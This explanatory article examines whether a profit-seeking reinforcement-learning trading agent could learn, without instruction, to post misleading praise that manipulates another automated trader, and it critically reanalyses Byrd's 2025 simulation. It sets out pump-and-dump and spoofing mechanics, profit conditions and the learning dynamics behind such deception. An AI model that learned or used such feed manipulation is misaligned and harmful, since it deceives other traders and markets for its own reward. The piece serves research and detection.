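# Can a trading agent learn to manipulate what another automated trader reads, and how could this be detected?

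## What does it mean for one trading agent to control what another reads?

Automated trading systems choose what to buy and sell and place the orders without a person approving each one. Many use only prices. Others also read text, such as headlines, company filings or social media posts, and trade on what it suggests about a company. Anyone can write a social media post, so a trader who knows that these systems are reading could buy a share, publish something flattering about the company, and sell once the systems have pushed the price up. People have used this scheme on human investors for decades. A newer possibility is that a second automated system, learning only from its own profits, could discover the scheme by trial and error without being told to mislead anyone.

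The problem involves two agents that trade on the same exchange, which matches buyers with sellers. The *reading agent* bases its trades on an *information feed*, the stream of posts, headlines or data that it takes in before each decision. The *posting agent* trades and also writes to this feed.

### The exchange

Suppose only one share trades there. The exchange keeps a limit order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. The bid is the highest price anyone currently offers to pay, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell. The gap between them is the spread, and the midpoint between them often serves as "the price". A market order trades at once against offers already in the book, while a limit order waits in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it.

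*Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example with a bid of 1.50 dollars and an ask of 1.53. The table shows how some of the example's orders change the book, with each row starting from the same book. A lot is the smallest quantity that the exchange trades.

| Arriving order | Bid | Ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting book) | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.515 |
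| Buy 3 lots, paying up to 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.520 |
| Buy 5 lots, paying up to 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.525 |
| Sell 4 lots, accepting 1.47 or more | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.505 |
| Offer to buy 3 lots at 1.51, and wait | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.520 |

A purchase uses up the cheapest offers first and then moves on to dearer ones, so a large buyer pays more per share and leaves a higher price behind. The change in price that an order causes is its price impact. The simplest model of it, which *Price Impact* (2009) takes from work by Kyle in 1985, makes the change proportional to the quantity traded:

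$$\Delta p = \lambda q$$

Here $q$ is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and $\lambda$ is larger in markets where few people are offering to trade. The model also assumes the change is permanent, though real price impact may be temporary.

The formula gives a rough idea of what a successful post is worth. Let the posting agent buy $v$ lots. The reading agent then buys $u$ lots because of a post, and the posting agent sells its $v$ lots again. If both of its orders trade gradually through the book, the posting agent's own purchase and sale push the price up and back down by the same amount, and the two effects cancel. The reading agent's purchase does not cancel, and it makes each of the $v$ lots worth $\lambda u$ more. After the posting agent has paid the spread $s$, its gain is

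$$v(\lambda u - s).$$

With $u = 0$ this is a loss. The post contributes only through $u$, the trading it causes, and that trading has to be large. In the example book, a five-lot purchase lifts the midpoint by one cent and the spread is three cents, so at the same rate the reading agent would have to buy more than fifteen lots for the posting agent to profit. A patient posting agent could profit from a smaller purchase by buying at 1.53, leaving an offer to sell at 1.55 in the book, and letting the reading agent's purchase fill it.

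### From text to an order

Automated traders turn text into orders in several ways. One uses a sentiment classifier, a language model that labels a text positive, neutral or negative and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), the reading agent adds up the confidences for each label over a sample of recent posts, regardless of whether the posts are true, and trades on the label with the highest total. Suppose it reads two negative posts at 0.9 each and three positive posts at 0.5 each. The negative total is 1.8 and the positive total is 1.5, so the agent sells. One more positive post at 0.5 would raise the positive total to 2.0, and the agent would buy instead.

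A large language model can also read the text itself. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes agents in which a program gathers prices, indicators and news into a prompt, asks the model for orders, and passes them to a broker or a simulator. *FinEvo* (2026), a study of simulated markets, includes a simpler version in which the model answers only buy, sell or hold and the software places an order of fixed size. Text can switch that agent from buying to selling, but it cannot increase the size of its orders.

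In *Track or Follow?*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) keep the language model further from the trading order. Their model answers set questions about each news item, such as whether the event helps or harms the company, by giving a probability for every permitted answer. Ordinary code then computes the position. The code lets news bring a stock into the portfolio only if the stock already ranks in the top 30 on prices, accounts and other trusted data, and it does not let news raise a holding above the size those data support. Such a rule caps $u$.

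Language models that trade regularly seem to respond to favourable text even when it does not predict returns. Wang replayed three periods of the US stock market to six models, and the five that traded regularly were all more likely to buy stocks with better news. The base chance of buying a given stock at a given step was 3.0%, and a rise of one standard deviation in the stock's news score added between 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Yet the score had almost no relation to the stock's return over the following five days (a rank correlation of 0.004). The headlines were real, not planted, so the result does not measure how easily an outsider could steer the models.

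### How much of the feed the posting agent controls

"Control" can mean very different amounts of power. In the weakest case, the posting agent adds posts to a feed that many others also write to. It cannot remove their posts, and its own post matters only when it tips the balance, as the fourth positive post did above. "Influence" would be a better word for this. Byrd's experiment, the direct test of the question, examined this weakest case.

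Choosing or ranking what the reader sees gives more power than writing it, and requires no writing. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from a fleet of language-model agents, most of which traded with simulated money at live prices. The agents' prompt listed the three largest gainers, the three largest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. At the cut-off between third and fourth place among the gainers, appearing on the list raised the rate at which agents picked an asset by a factor of 1.75 (interval 1.49 to 2.06). Assets on either side of the cut-off were otherwise similar. Whoever sets the length and order of such a list therefore steers trades without making any claim that could be false.

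Control is strongest when the posting agent is the reading agent's only source of information, such as the one data service it uses to learn about a small company. Laboratory studies of communication between learning agents often use a similar setup, with a private channel from one agent to another, so their findings do not carry over directly to a feed with many sources.

A feed with limited room can blur the line between these cases. Wang's prompt shows at most three headlines per stock, and the system of Feng and colleagues reads the 40 most recent items about a stock each week. A sender who published fast enough could in principle crowd out everyone else, and so select what the reader sees by adding to the feed. Wang's prompt offers some protection by listing confirmed stories before recent ones, and the system of Feng and colleagues does so by discarding repeated headlines.

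### Manipulation through information, trades and orders

A trader can distort a price through what it says, what it trades, or the orders it displays. A pump and dump relies on what the trader says. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Pump and Dump Schemes* explains that promoters raise a share's price with false or misleading statements, then sell their own holdings into the demand. The price typically falls afterwards, and the buyers lose money.

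A trader can mislead others without making any statement if they draw conclusions from its trades. Allen and Gale (1992) conclude in *Stock-Price Manipulation* that a speculator with no special knowledge can profit simply by buying and then selling, even when everyone else is rational, provided that the others think the speculator might know something. The purchase then works as a false signal of that knowledge.

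Spoofing uses orders that never trade. US law, according to the derivatives regulator CFTC, describes it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". A trader might do this because an order can move the midpoint without trading. In the last row of the table, an offer to buy three lots at 1.51 raises the midpoint by half a cent, exactly as much as actually buying three lots does, and the trader can withdraw it a moment later at no cost if nobody has accepted it.

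These distinctions matter because the posting agent can trade, place orders and write posts. If it makes more money when a reading agent joins the market, the cause could be its posts, its trades or its orders.

### How the posting agent learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to more reward become more likely. At each step the agent observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*. For the posting agent the state might be its own holdings and the current order book. The action has two parts: how much to buy or sell, and how favourable a post to write. The reward is the change in the value of its account. What training produces is a *policy*, a rule that maps each state to an action. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, write the goal of training as

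$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_{t}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over many steps, so training can favour an action that earns nothing now if it raises profits later. A post is an action of this sort. It brings in no money itself.

The formula doesn't measure whether a post is true. Training adjusts the tone of a post the same way it adjusts the size of an order, based on what happened to the account afterwards. A conventional trading program with fixed rules would produce misleading posts only if a programmer had written a rule for them, but an agent trained this way could produce them without such a rule.

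### One post, three possible histories

Suppose the posting agent owns the share and publishes a glowing post about it. Its operator may have told it to praise whatever it holds, in which case the deception is the operator's and an investigator could find the instructions. Without any such instruction, the agent may have learned to write glowing posts because higher profits followed them in training. Or it may have bought the share because its forecast was favourable, and the post reports that forecast. People often recommend shares they own, and they are not lying if they believe what they say. For a machine, the closest equivalent of an honest opinion is a post that agrees with the estimate it trades on.

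The text of the post and the profit could be identical in all three histories. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which helps to locate the difference. The incentive is present in all three, since anyone who owns a share gains when others buy it. Intent is harder to establish. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) repeats a proposal that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An instructed language model might meet that description by writing out its plan. A policy shaped by trial and error leaves no such plan to read, and whether it could satisfy a legal test of intent is a further question.

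### What has to be shown

A posting agent has learned to manipulate a reading agent if its posts change the reading agent's trades and it writes as it does because the reading agent's response raised the posting agent's reward in training.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signaling", in which a learning agent's messages relate to what it observes or does, from "positive listening", in which messages change the receiver's behaviour. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which payoffs depend on both players' moves, and let them exchange messages that did not directly affect the payoffs. In one scenario, the messages carried information about the sender's next move but had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of the task and of the way the policy was built.

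Posts that match an agent's holdings are weak evidence of manipulation, because an honest owner's posts would match too, and so might those of an agent that everyone ignores.

For the first part of the claim, Lowe and colleagues propose a direct measurement. Hold fixed everything else that the receiver observes, exchange one message for another, and record how the probabilities of its actions change. In a single situation, with messages $m$ and actions $a$, the causal influence of the message is

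$$\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\,p(a\mid m)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)},$$

and the final figure is the average over many situations. It is zero for a reading agent that ignores the feed. Suppose instead that the agent buys 80% of the time after a favourable post and 20% of the time after an unfavourable one, and that the two are equally common. The influence is then about 0.28 bits, where 1 bit would mean that the post settled the matter. Comparing posts and trades only after pooling all situations can miss the effect. An agent that buys on praise in a calm market and sells on praise after a sharp rise may look, on average, as though it were not listening.

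Profit is a poor substitute for this measurement. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that agents may do better with a message channel only because its extra capacity helped them learn. Profit can also fail to show an influence that exists. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' prompts, their returns hardly changed, although news had plainly affected what the models bought.

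Testing the second part of the claim requires comparing two otherwise identical posting agents, one trained in a market where the reading agent sees its posts and one whose posts reach nobody. If both end up praising what they own, the praise is a by-product. Evidence of exploitation would be a posting pattern that appears only in the first market and prompts the reading agent to place orders when the posting agent gains from them.

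## How could an agent that only seeks profit discover this?

A posting agent will learn to mislead a reader only if misleading posts earn money and its training can detect that they do. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) distinguishes these two conditions for a trader that distorts prices only through its trades. A profitable scheme may exist, but ordinary price movements may hide its profit from any learner.

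### One round trip

A round trip means buying some shares and later selling the same number. In this example, the share price starts at $20.00, each share bought permanently raises it by L = $0.0001, and each share sold permanently lowers it by the same amount. The posting agent buys x = 1,000 shares and publishes a post praising the stock. The reading agent buys q = 300 shares because of the post. The posting agent then sells its shares, and the reading agent sells later. Each order is filled gradually, so its average price is halfway between the prices before and after it.

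| Step | Price before | Price after | Average paid or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting agent buys 1,000 | $20.00 | $20.10 | $20.050 |
| Reading agent buys 300 | $20.10 | $20.13 | $20.115 |
| Posting agent sells 1,000 | $20.13 | $20.03 | $20.080 |
| Reading agent sells 300 | $20.03 | $20.00 | $20.015 |

The posting agent's own ten cents cancel, as before, and the reading agent's three cents are worth $30 on 1,000 shares. The posting agent must also pay half the spread, h, on each share it buys and again on each share it sells. With p as the starting price, its profit is

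$$x\left(p+\tfrac{Lx}{2}+Lq-h\right)-x\left(p+\tfrac{Lx}{2}+h\right)=xLq-2hx.$$

This is the earlier estimate $v(\lambda u - s)$, counted in shares instead of lots. If h is $0.005, the spread costs $10 and the posting agent keeps $20. If the reading agent bought only 50 shares, the posting agent would lose $5. It breaks even when the reading agent buys 100 shares, because that purchase raises the price by one cent, which equals the spread.

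The reading agent bought while the price still included the posting agent's ten cents and sold after it no longer did, so it lost ten cents on each of 300 shares. Its total loss of $30, or xLq, equals the posting agent's gain before the spread. If the reading agent had sold first, the posting agent would have lost the $10 it paid in spread.

The posting agent's reward therefore needs no term for harming anyone. By contrast, *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) tests scripted attacks on a team of trading agents and proposes, as a next step, a learning attacker whose reward rises as the victims' profits fall. Such an attacker would be doing what its designers wanted. An agent rewarded only for its own profit reaches the same victim through xLq.

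### What the cancellation depends on

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) proves a similar result for a market that executes orders in batches. Each order trades, on average, at the midpoint of the batch's price move, so a trader's own impact does not affect its expected profit, and it earns money only by trading ahead of other people's predictable orders. The midpoint price is essential because if every order traded entirely at the price it left behind, the posting agent in the example would pay $100 more for the same round trip, and the reader's 300 shares would fall far short of covering that.

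In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), Huberman and Stanzl proved that if price impact is permanent and stays the same over time, it must be linear in order size to stop a trader from profiting by round trips alone. If impact grows more slowly than order size, a trader can profit by buying in small steps and selling in one block. Tsaknaki and colleagues use a rule in which impact grows with order size to the power 0.1, so twenty purchases of one share raise the price by 20 units, while one sale of twenty shares lowers it by only 1.35.

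Measured impact is curved. *Price Impact* gives powers of about 0.1 to 0.3 for single trades and adds that the effect fades with time, so a linear and permanent rule may be reasonable only over days. But curved impact doesn't always make manipulation profitable through trading alone. In the model of *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), impact is curved and no round trip has a negative expected cost, at least when costs are measured in logarithms of the price. The linear rule is best treated as a baseline because it sets the profit from trading alone to zero, so any remaining profit comes from the reader.

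The profit would be much smaller if the effect of the posting agent's purchase on the price had faded by the time it sells, while the reader's purchase still had its full effect. The profit would then be $x(Lq - Lx - 2h)$, because the agent pays for its own impact both when it buys and when it sells. If the reader buys 300 shares, the agent's best position is 100 shares instead of 1,000, and it earns $1.

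Even if a trader can't profit from manipulating a market alone, they may be able to profit by triggering someone else's orders. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) studies funds that must cut their holdings when recent prices have swung widely. A trader can create a brief swing and profit from the forced selling. Recent prices are these funds' information feed, and anyone who trades can change them. Whether the manipulation is profitable also depends here on the size of the funds' response. The paper's cautious estimate is that the market is safe while such funds hold less than about 0.165 of a day's trading volume. When they hold a full day's volume, the market fails the paper's test in 66.8% of the simulated conditions.

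### From random posts to a rule

An untrained agent's posts have no useful relation to its holdings. If the policy chooses a tone between −1 (scathing) and 1 (glowing), and the training program adds a random amount to each choice, some posts will be warmer than the policy proposed and others cooler. The agent may also be "short", meaning it has sold borrowed shares and gains when the price falls.

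If an agent holds 1,000 shares, a positive post that brings 300 shares of buying adds $30 to its account, and a negative post that brings 300 shares of selling takes $30 away. If the agent is short 1,000 shares, the signs reverse. An agent that is long as often as short would find no connection between praise and reward if it considered only tone, so it has to observe its own holdings and choose the tone of its posts accordingly.

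A policy with a single adjustable number, w, is enough to show how training makes the connection. Let the tone be $wx + \varepsilon$, where x is the agent's holding (negative when it is short) and $\varepsilon$ is the random amount. At w = 0 the posts ignore the holdings. A positive w means that the agent praises what it owns and runs down what it is short. After each post, the simplest kind of policy-gradient learning changes w by

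$$\Delta w=\eta\,(R-b)\,\varepsilon\,x,$$

where R is the reward that followed, b the average reward and $\eta$ a small step size. Suppose the agent owned shares, the post came out warmer than planned and the reward beat the average. All three factors are positive, so w goes up. If the agent was short and a cooler post paid off, two negative factors multiply to a positive one and w goes up again.

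Many of these changes will be wrong, since the price moves for other reasons, but their average is not. If the reading agent buys $ka$ shares in response to a tone of $a$, the average change in w is

$$\eta\,L\,k\,x^{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

This is positive whether the agent is long or short. It is zero if orders do not move prices (L), if the reader ignores the post (k), if the agent holds nothing (x), or if the posts never vary. When none of these is the case, training pushes the agent to praise whatever it owns, even though nothing in the calculation represents a belief, a lie or a victim.

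Larger systems do this with neural networks. Tsaknaki and colleagues use a common design with two networks. The "critic" learns to predict later reward from the agent's situation and action, and the "actor" chooses actions, shifting towards those the critic rates more highly. Their program adds a lot of random variation at first and less as training goes on. It also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, so one lucky post can contribute to many updates.

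### Reward before any sale

The reward is the change in the value of the whole account, including shares, so the agent is rewarded as soon as the price of its shares rises. If the reward counted only cash, the agent would get nothing for the rise until it sold.

If the account values shares at the midpoint price, the posting agent is $45 ahead on paper after buying and paying half the spread. It buys at an average of $20.05, but its own buying lifts the price to $20.10. The reading agent's purchase adds $30. Selling then costs $55, because the posting agent pushes the price down as it sells and pays half the spread again, so the total is still $20.

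The $30 arrives as soon as the reading agent buys, soon after the post that caused it, which makes the connection much easier to learn. But an agent that never sells keeps $75 on paper, $45 of which came from its own buying. If each training session ends before the agent has to sell, it can learn to pump the price without learning to dump its holdings. To measure what the posts were worth, a researcher should therefore include the cost of selling everything at the end.

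Large holdings strengthen the motive to manipulate. *Meta-CTA Trading Strategies and Rational Market Failures* (2022) points out that a losing round trip can be worth making if it raises the value of a bigger position the trader already holds. The owner of 10,000 shares gains $100 on paper for each cent the price rises, so they could lose almost $100 on the trades that raised it by a cent and still come out ahead on paper.

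A post doesn't even have this cost. The break-even figure of 100 shares applies only to an agent deciding whether to buy in order to post, not to one that holds the shares anyway, perhaps because its forecast was favourable. If the reader responds to praise by buying only 50 shares, such an agent loses $5 on the round trip, compared with $10 if it stays silent. Praise improves its result whenever the reader buys any shares in response. Given enough data, an agent could therefore learn to praise shares it owns even when the reader buys too few to make the full scheme profitable.

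### What the agent can do without

The agent does not need to read or write text. In Byrd's design, it outputs a number for the tone of a post, and a separate language model writes the post from that number without being told what the agent holds. Because one part learns from profit and the other writes the posts, an investigator who examined either part alone might find nothing wrong with it.

The agent does not need to know how the reader works either. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) describes an extreme case. One agent could only add irrelevant numbers to what a second agent observed while that second agent was still learning. Without access to the second agent's parameters, the first learned to send numbers that either wrecked or improved the second agent's performance. The numbers worked by interfering with the second agent's training, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a reader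 with fixed rules. A fixed reader should, if anything, be easier to exploit, because the posting agent only has to learn which posts come before a price rise.

Nor does it need an instruction to deceive. Byrd told the agent only to maximise reward.

### What it cannot do without

The agent needs a channel that reaches the reader, and finding one can be hard. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) describe a maze where one agent knows which of two exits is correct and must tell another, but its messages get through only from certain phone booths. Neither walking to a booth nor sending a message brings an immediate reward, so the agent has no reason to try either until both agents happen to do everything right. Lo and colleagues overcame this by adding a reward for actions that change what the other agent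 observes. A posting agent doesn't need to search for a channel if its designer has already connected it to the feed.

The reader must respond in a way that the agent can learn. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* proves that irrelevant messages have no influence on victims that keep a separate table entry for every situation they meet. For such a reader, k is zero, and training will not help the agent.

Finally, the agent must train in an environment where its actions can move prices. Developers often train trading agents on recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. Aldridge describes a companion study that trained agents this way on about two years of hourly cryptocurrency data. An agent with a posting channel could not learn to exploit it under those conditions, since neither its posts nor anyone's response to them would change the next price. This protection ends if the developer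 lets the agent keep learning in a live market, because L is then no longer zero.

### Where learning fails

Connecting an action to its later consequences is called the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) lists delayed effects and actions with little influence among the main difficulties, and notes that real feedback is usually noisy. A posting agent can face all three.

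Noise is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the average gain per round trip is $20, and ordinary price movements add noise with a standard deviation of about $100. After n round trips, the standard error of the average gain is $100 divided by the square root of n, so the $20 gain equals two standard errors when n is 100. The table repeats the calculation for other readers.

| Shares the reader buys | Average profit | Round trips until profit or loss equals two standard errors |
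|---|---|---|
| 50 | −$5 | 1,600 |
| 100 | $0 | never |
| 150 | $5 | 1,600 |
| 300 | $20 | 100 |
| 600 | $50 | 16 |

Two standard errors is only a rough guide. After 100 round trips, the measured average would exceed that threshold about half the time, and a learning algorithm changes its policy without a significance test. To learn that the post contributes to the profit, and not just the trade, the agent also has to compare tones. If praise brings 300 shares of buying and a neutral post brings none, profit differs by $30 per round trip, and detecting that difference by the same standard requires about 89 round trips with each tone.

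Shorter round trips reduce the number of repetitions the agent needs, because price noise grows roughly with the square root of time. A round trip that takes four times as long has twice the noise and needs four times as many repetitions. Trading more shares does not help, because the gain and the noise grow together. At one round trip every two minutes, an agent could complete 195 in a US trading day of six and a half hours. It could gather its 100 examples in under three and a half hours and 1,600 in about eight trading days, assuming the reader behaved the same way throughout.

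The experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues shows how much volatility matters, though their agent wrote no posts. In their simulated market, the curved impact rule makes a lone round trip profitable. The agent saw only its holdings, the time and the price, and after 500 practice sessions it settled on buying for twenty steps and selling everything at the last step. Over 1,000 new sessions, it made a statistically detectable profit when volatility was 0.002 or 0.003. At 0.0168, a value based on Microsoft's shares, noise hid any profit from both the agent's strategy and a schedule computed with full knowledge of the market.

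Their result is weaker evidence of discovery than it may appear. The reward, as printed, credits the agent at each step with the price times the quantity it buys, which favours steady buying whether or not a profit follows. When they reversed the sign, the agent sold first. Buying first and selling first can both be profitable in that market, so the reward may have led the agent to a profitable schedule that it would not have found if rewarded only for profit.

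Delay makes the noise worse. If the reading agent acts once a minute, the posting agent may trade and post again before the reading agent responds to the first post, so any of several actions could have caused the reward that follows. Discounting is a smaller problem when round trips are short. If each step reduces the weight of later rewards by 1%, a reward two steps away keeps 98% of its weight, and one a hundred steps away keeps 37%.

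High trading costs can prevent the agent from learning to manipulate the reader. Early in training, the tone of its posts is random, so the reader's orders hurt the agent as often as they help, and the average round trip loses the $10 spread. The agent may therefore learn to stop trading. Once it has no holdings, its posts no longer affect its reward, so it can't learn that better posts would have made trading profitable. Aldridge finds a related problem in a population of learners who can choose to trade ahead of a herd. Trading ahead earns 0.185 per unit when nobody else does it and 0.216 when everyone does, against a fee of 0.2. When 15% of the learners began by trading ahead, the share fell to about 1%, and when 40% did, it rose to 98%.

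An agent that has another profitable reason to trade avoids this problem. It holds shares from the start and pays the spread whether or not it posts, so each post tests how the reader responds at no extra cost.

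## What happened when the experiment was run?

Byrd put a posting agent and a reading agent into the same simulated stock market. The posting agent made an average of $533 a day when it could only trade, and $803 when it could also write posts for the reading agent's feed. Byrd concludes that the posting agent learned to influence the reading agent for its own profit. The published tables fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because the difference could plausibly be due to chance and almost none of the extra money came from the reading agent.

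Byrd released the study as a preprint on 22 February 2025 and presented a conference version, *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (Byrd, 2025), in Singapore that November. The tables examined below come from the preprint, and any figures revised in the conference version would replace those given here.

### The recorded market and the feed

The experiment simulated a market using Nasdaq's records of every order, at every price, on five days for nine symbols: eight companies (Apple, AMD, Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Nvidia, Palantir and Tesla) and SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index. As Byrd (2025) explains in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, the simulator sends each recorded order to a working exchange at its historical time. The agents' orders enter the same book, so they can move the price. The recorded orders arrive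 at the same times and with the same limits whatever the agents do, so a recorded seller never withdraws an offer in response to suspicious buying.

Byrd also had to create a feed, and kept it offline to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud. For each stock and day, a program randomly picked 100 recorded orders a minute, took the ten orders before each one, and had Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, write posts about them. The posts were written as either a fictional analyst, who could form any opinion, or a fictional day trader, whose tone had to match the direction of the next recorded order. The day trader's posts therefore gave the feed some real information about what traders were about to do.

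The reading agent acted about once a minute. It took a random sample of the posts published since its last action, labelled them with a sentiment classifier called RoBERTa, and turned the labels into a trade by the rule described earlier. It did not learn, so it could not start giving the posts less weight.

The rule that Byrd's reading agent follows assumes that the mood of recent posts predicts the next price movement, which is doubtful even without manipulation. *Assessing The Impact of AI Agents Influence on Financial Markets*, an earlier student project by Jorgensen that Byrd supervised, found that the mood on a Reddit forum followed GameStop's share price during the 2021 surge and did not lead it. Without the posting agent, the reading agent made an average of $10.91 a day and lost money in five of the nine symbols.

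### What the posting agent saw and did

The posting agent made a decision roughly every 30 seconds. It observed its own holdings, its open orders and the last 20 snapshots of the order book, taken five seconds apart. It did not observe the feed or the reading agent's holdings.

The agent chose two numbers at each decision. The first, between −2 and 2, set how many thousand shares to buy or sell. Byrd limited the agent to owning at most 1,000 shares or being short at most 1,000, so a single order could take it from one limit to the other. The second number, between −1 and 1, set the tone of a post. Llama wrote inconsistent posts when Byrd gave it the number, so the final program turned the number into words such as "extremely negative" or "neutral". Llama also received the latest orders and an instruction to add information about the company from its training.

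The posts varied in quality. When the chosen tone was very high, Llama wrote that Apple was about to experience a "MAJOR MOONSHOT". Another post accused other traders of a pump and dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened. A third said its author was shorting Apple while waiting for the price to bounce. If the classifier mislabeled posts like these, the reading agent would have received a different tone from the one the posting agent chose. Byrd does not report how often the classifier's label matched the chosen tone.

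The reward was the percentage change in the value of the agent's account since its last action. All accounts began at zero dollars, so Byrd added a fixed amount to every valuation to keep the percentages on a similar scale. The valuation included unsold shares, and the paper does not report whether the agent sold after praising a stock, so the "dump" in the conference version's title is an interpretation.

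### How the agent learned

Byrd trained the agent with an algorithm called TD3, short for "twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient". It is a version of the actor and critic design described earlier, with two critics instead of one. At each update, the program draws 32 of the agent's stored decisions at random and calculates a target for each:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\min\big(Q_1(s',\tilde a),\,Q_2(s',\tilde a)\big).$$

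Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next observation, and $\tilde a$ is the action the actor would take next, plus a little noise. $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are two critics' predictions of all the reward still to come. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.99, so a reward ten minutes later kept 82% of its weight. Both critics then adjust their predictions for the stored decision towards $y$.

The algorithm uses two critics because a single critic makes errors, and the actor would drift towards the actions that critic overrated. Using the lower of the two predictions counteracts this. Byrd's program updated the actor once for every two updates of the critics, which is the delay that "delayed" refers to. The targets come from slower copies of the networks, which move 2% of the way towards the current versions at each update.

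The actor improves by shifting its outputs in whichever direction raises a critic's prediction, so it will learn a useful tone only if the critics have learned how tone and holdings together affect profit. The critics had little data for this, since the agent wrote only about 150,000 posts across 180 trials, or roughly 830 per trial.

### Profits with and without posts

Byrd first tested the posting agent without the reader or any posts. In each run, the agent passed five times through one hour of a single stock's trading day. Byrd then measured its profit on the same hour (in-sample) and on a half-hour later that day. Over 720 runs, the average in-sample profit was $518. (The text of the paper gives $532.87, but that is the average from the next experiment.) The average for the later half-hour was $20.29. Even if that figure is doubled to allow for the shorter period, the agent's profit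 was more than 90% lower on prices it had not seen.

The main comparison had two arms of 180 trials each. Both agents traded in each arm, but the posting agent's posts reached the feed in only one. Byrd reports only in-sample results for both arms because he designed the experiment to study how the agents interact, not how well their learning carries over. The table shows average profit in dollars per day, where a "day" again seems to mean one hour of trading.

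| Symbol | Posting agent, no posts | Posting agent, with posts | Change | Change for reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 570 | 893 | +323 | +1 |
| AMD | 437 | 1,200 | +762 | −7 |
| Amazon | 773 | 1,086 | +312 | −58 |
| Alphabet | 742 | 299 | −443 | −10 |
| Intel | 95 | 117 | +22 | −2 |
| Nvidia | 751 | 1,273 | +521 | +16 |
| Palantir | 33 | −15 | −48 | +8 |
| SPY | 568 | 1,032 | +464 | +22 |
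| Tesla | 826 | 1,344 | +518 | +8 |
| **Average** | **533** | **803** | **+270** | **−2.45** |

The posting agent's profit rose by 50% on average and increased in seven of the nine symbols. The reading agent's average loss grew by 14%, from $17.30 to $19.75. Byrd takes these results as evidence that the posting agent learned to choose the tone of its posts so that the reading agent's trades would benefit it.

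The comparison is sensibly designed because the same two agents trade on the same recorded days, and the arms differ in whether the posts reach the reader. The posts are therefore the natural explanation for any real difference in profit, but Byrd does not test whether there is one. The calculations that follow are not Byrd's, but they use only the averages, standard deviations and percentiles in the published tables.

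### Where the extra money came from

Byrd charged no fees, so if the same price is used to value everyone's shares, one trader's gain must be matched by losses elsewhere. The posting agent gained $270.17 more per day with posts, and the reading agent lost $2.45 more, which is less than 1% of that gain. The other $267.72 came from the recorded orders.

In the round-trip model of the previous section, the reading agent's loss equals the posting agent's gain before the spread, but in Byrd's results the gain was 110 times the loss. The reading agent did better in five of the nine symbols when the posts reached it. Its overall decline came entirely from Amazon, since its result improved by an average of $4.45 across the other eight symbols.

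The posts could still have caused the gain. If a post led the reading agent to buy and this raised the price, recorded buyers who accept whatever price the exchange offers would pay more, and the posting agent could profit by selling to them. In a real market, some of those buyers might have waited or gone elsewhere, so a profit made this way would depend partly on recorded traders being unable to react.

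The recording also makes such a profit harder to earn. After the reading agent pushes the price up, new sell orders keep arriving at their historical prices, which tends to pull the price back down. The posting agent acts only about every 30 seconds, so the higher price has to last until its next decision.

The paper does not state how many shares the reading agent bought. This matters because small orders may not have raised the price enough to cover the spread. The reading agent's profits varied about one fourteenth as much as the posting agent's, which suggests that it held far fewer shares, although frequent switches between buying and selling could also explain the difference.

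### Whether the gain could be chance

The posting agent's results varied widely between trials. For Nvidia, they ranged from a loss of $3,633 to a gain of $3,656 in the arm without posts. Averages of such varied results can change substantially by chance.

The standard error measures how far. With 180 trials spread over nine symbols, each arm has 20 trials per symbol. If $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the standard deviations for symbol $i$ without and with posts, the standard error of the average difference is

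$$\frac{1}{9}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\frac{s_i^2+t_i^2}{20}}\approx \$197.$$

The $270 gain is about 1.4 standard errors above zero. If posting made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $116 to a gain of $657. The count of seven symbols out of nine adds little evidence, since nine coin tosses give at least seven heads 9% of the time. The symbols also often rise and fall together, so they are not nine independent results.

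The same method applies to Byrd's other comparisons.

| What changed | Whose profit | Change per day | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts reached the feed | Posting agent | +$270 | $197 | 1.4 |
| Posts reached the feed | Reading agent | −$2.45 | $14 | 0.2 |
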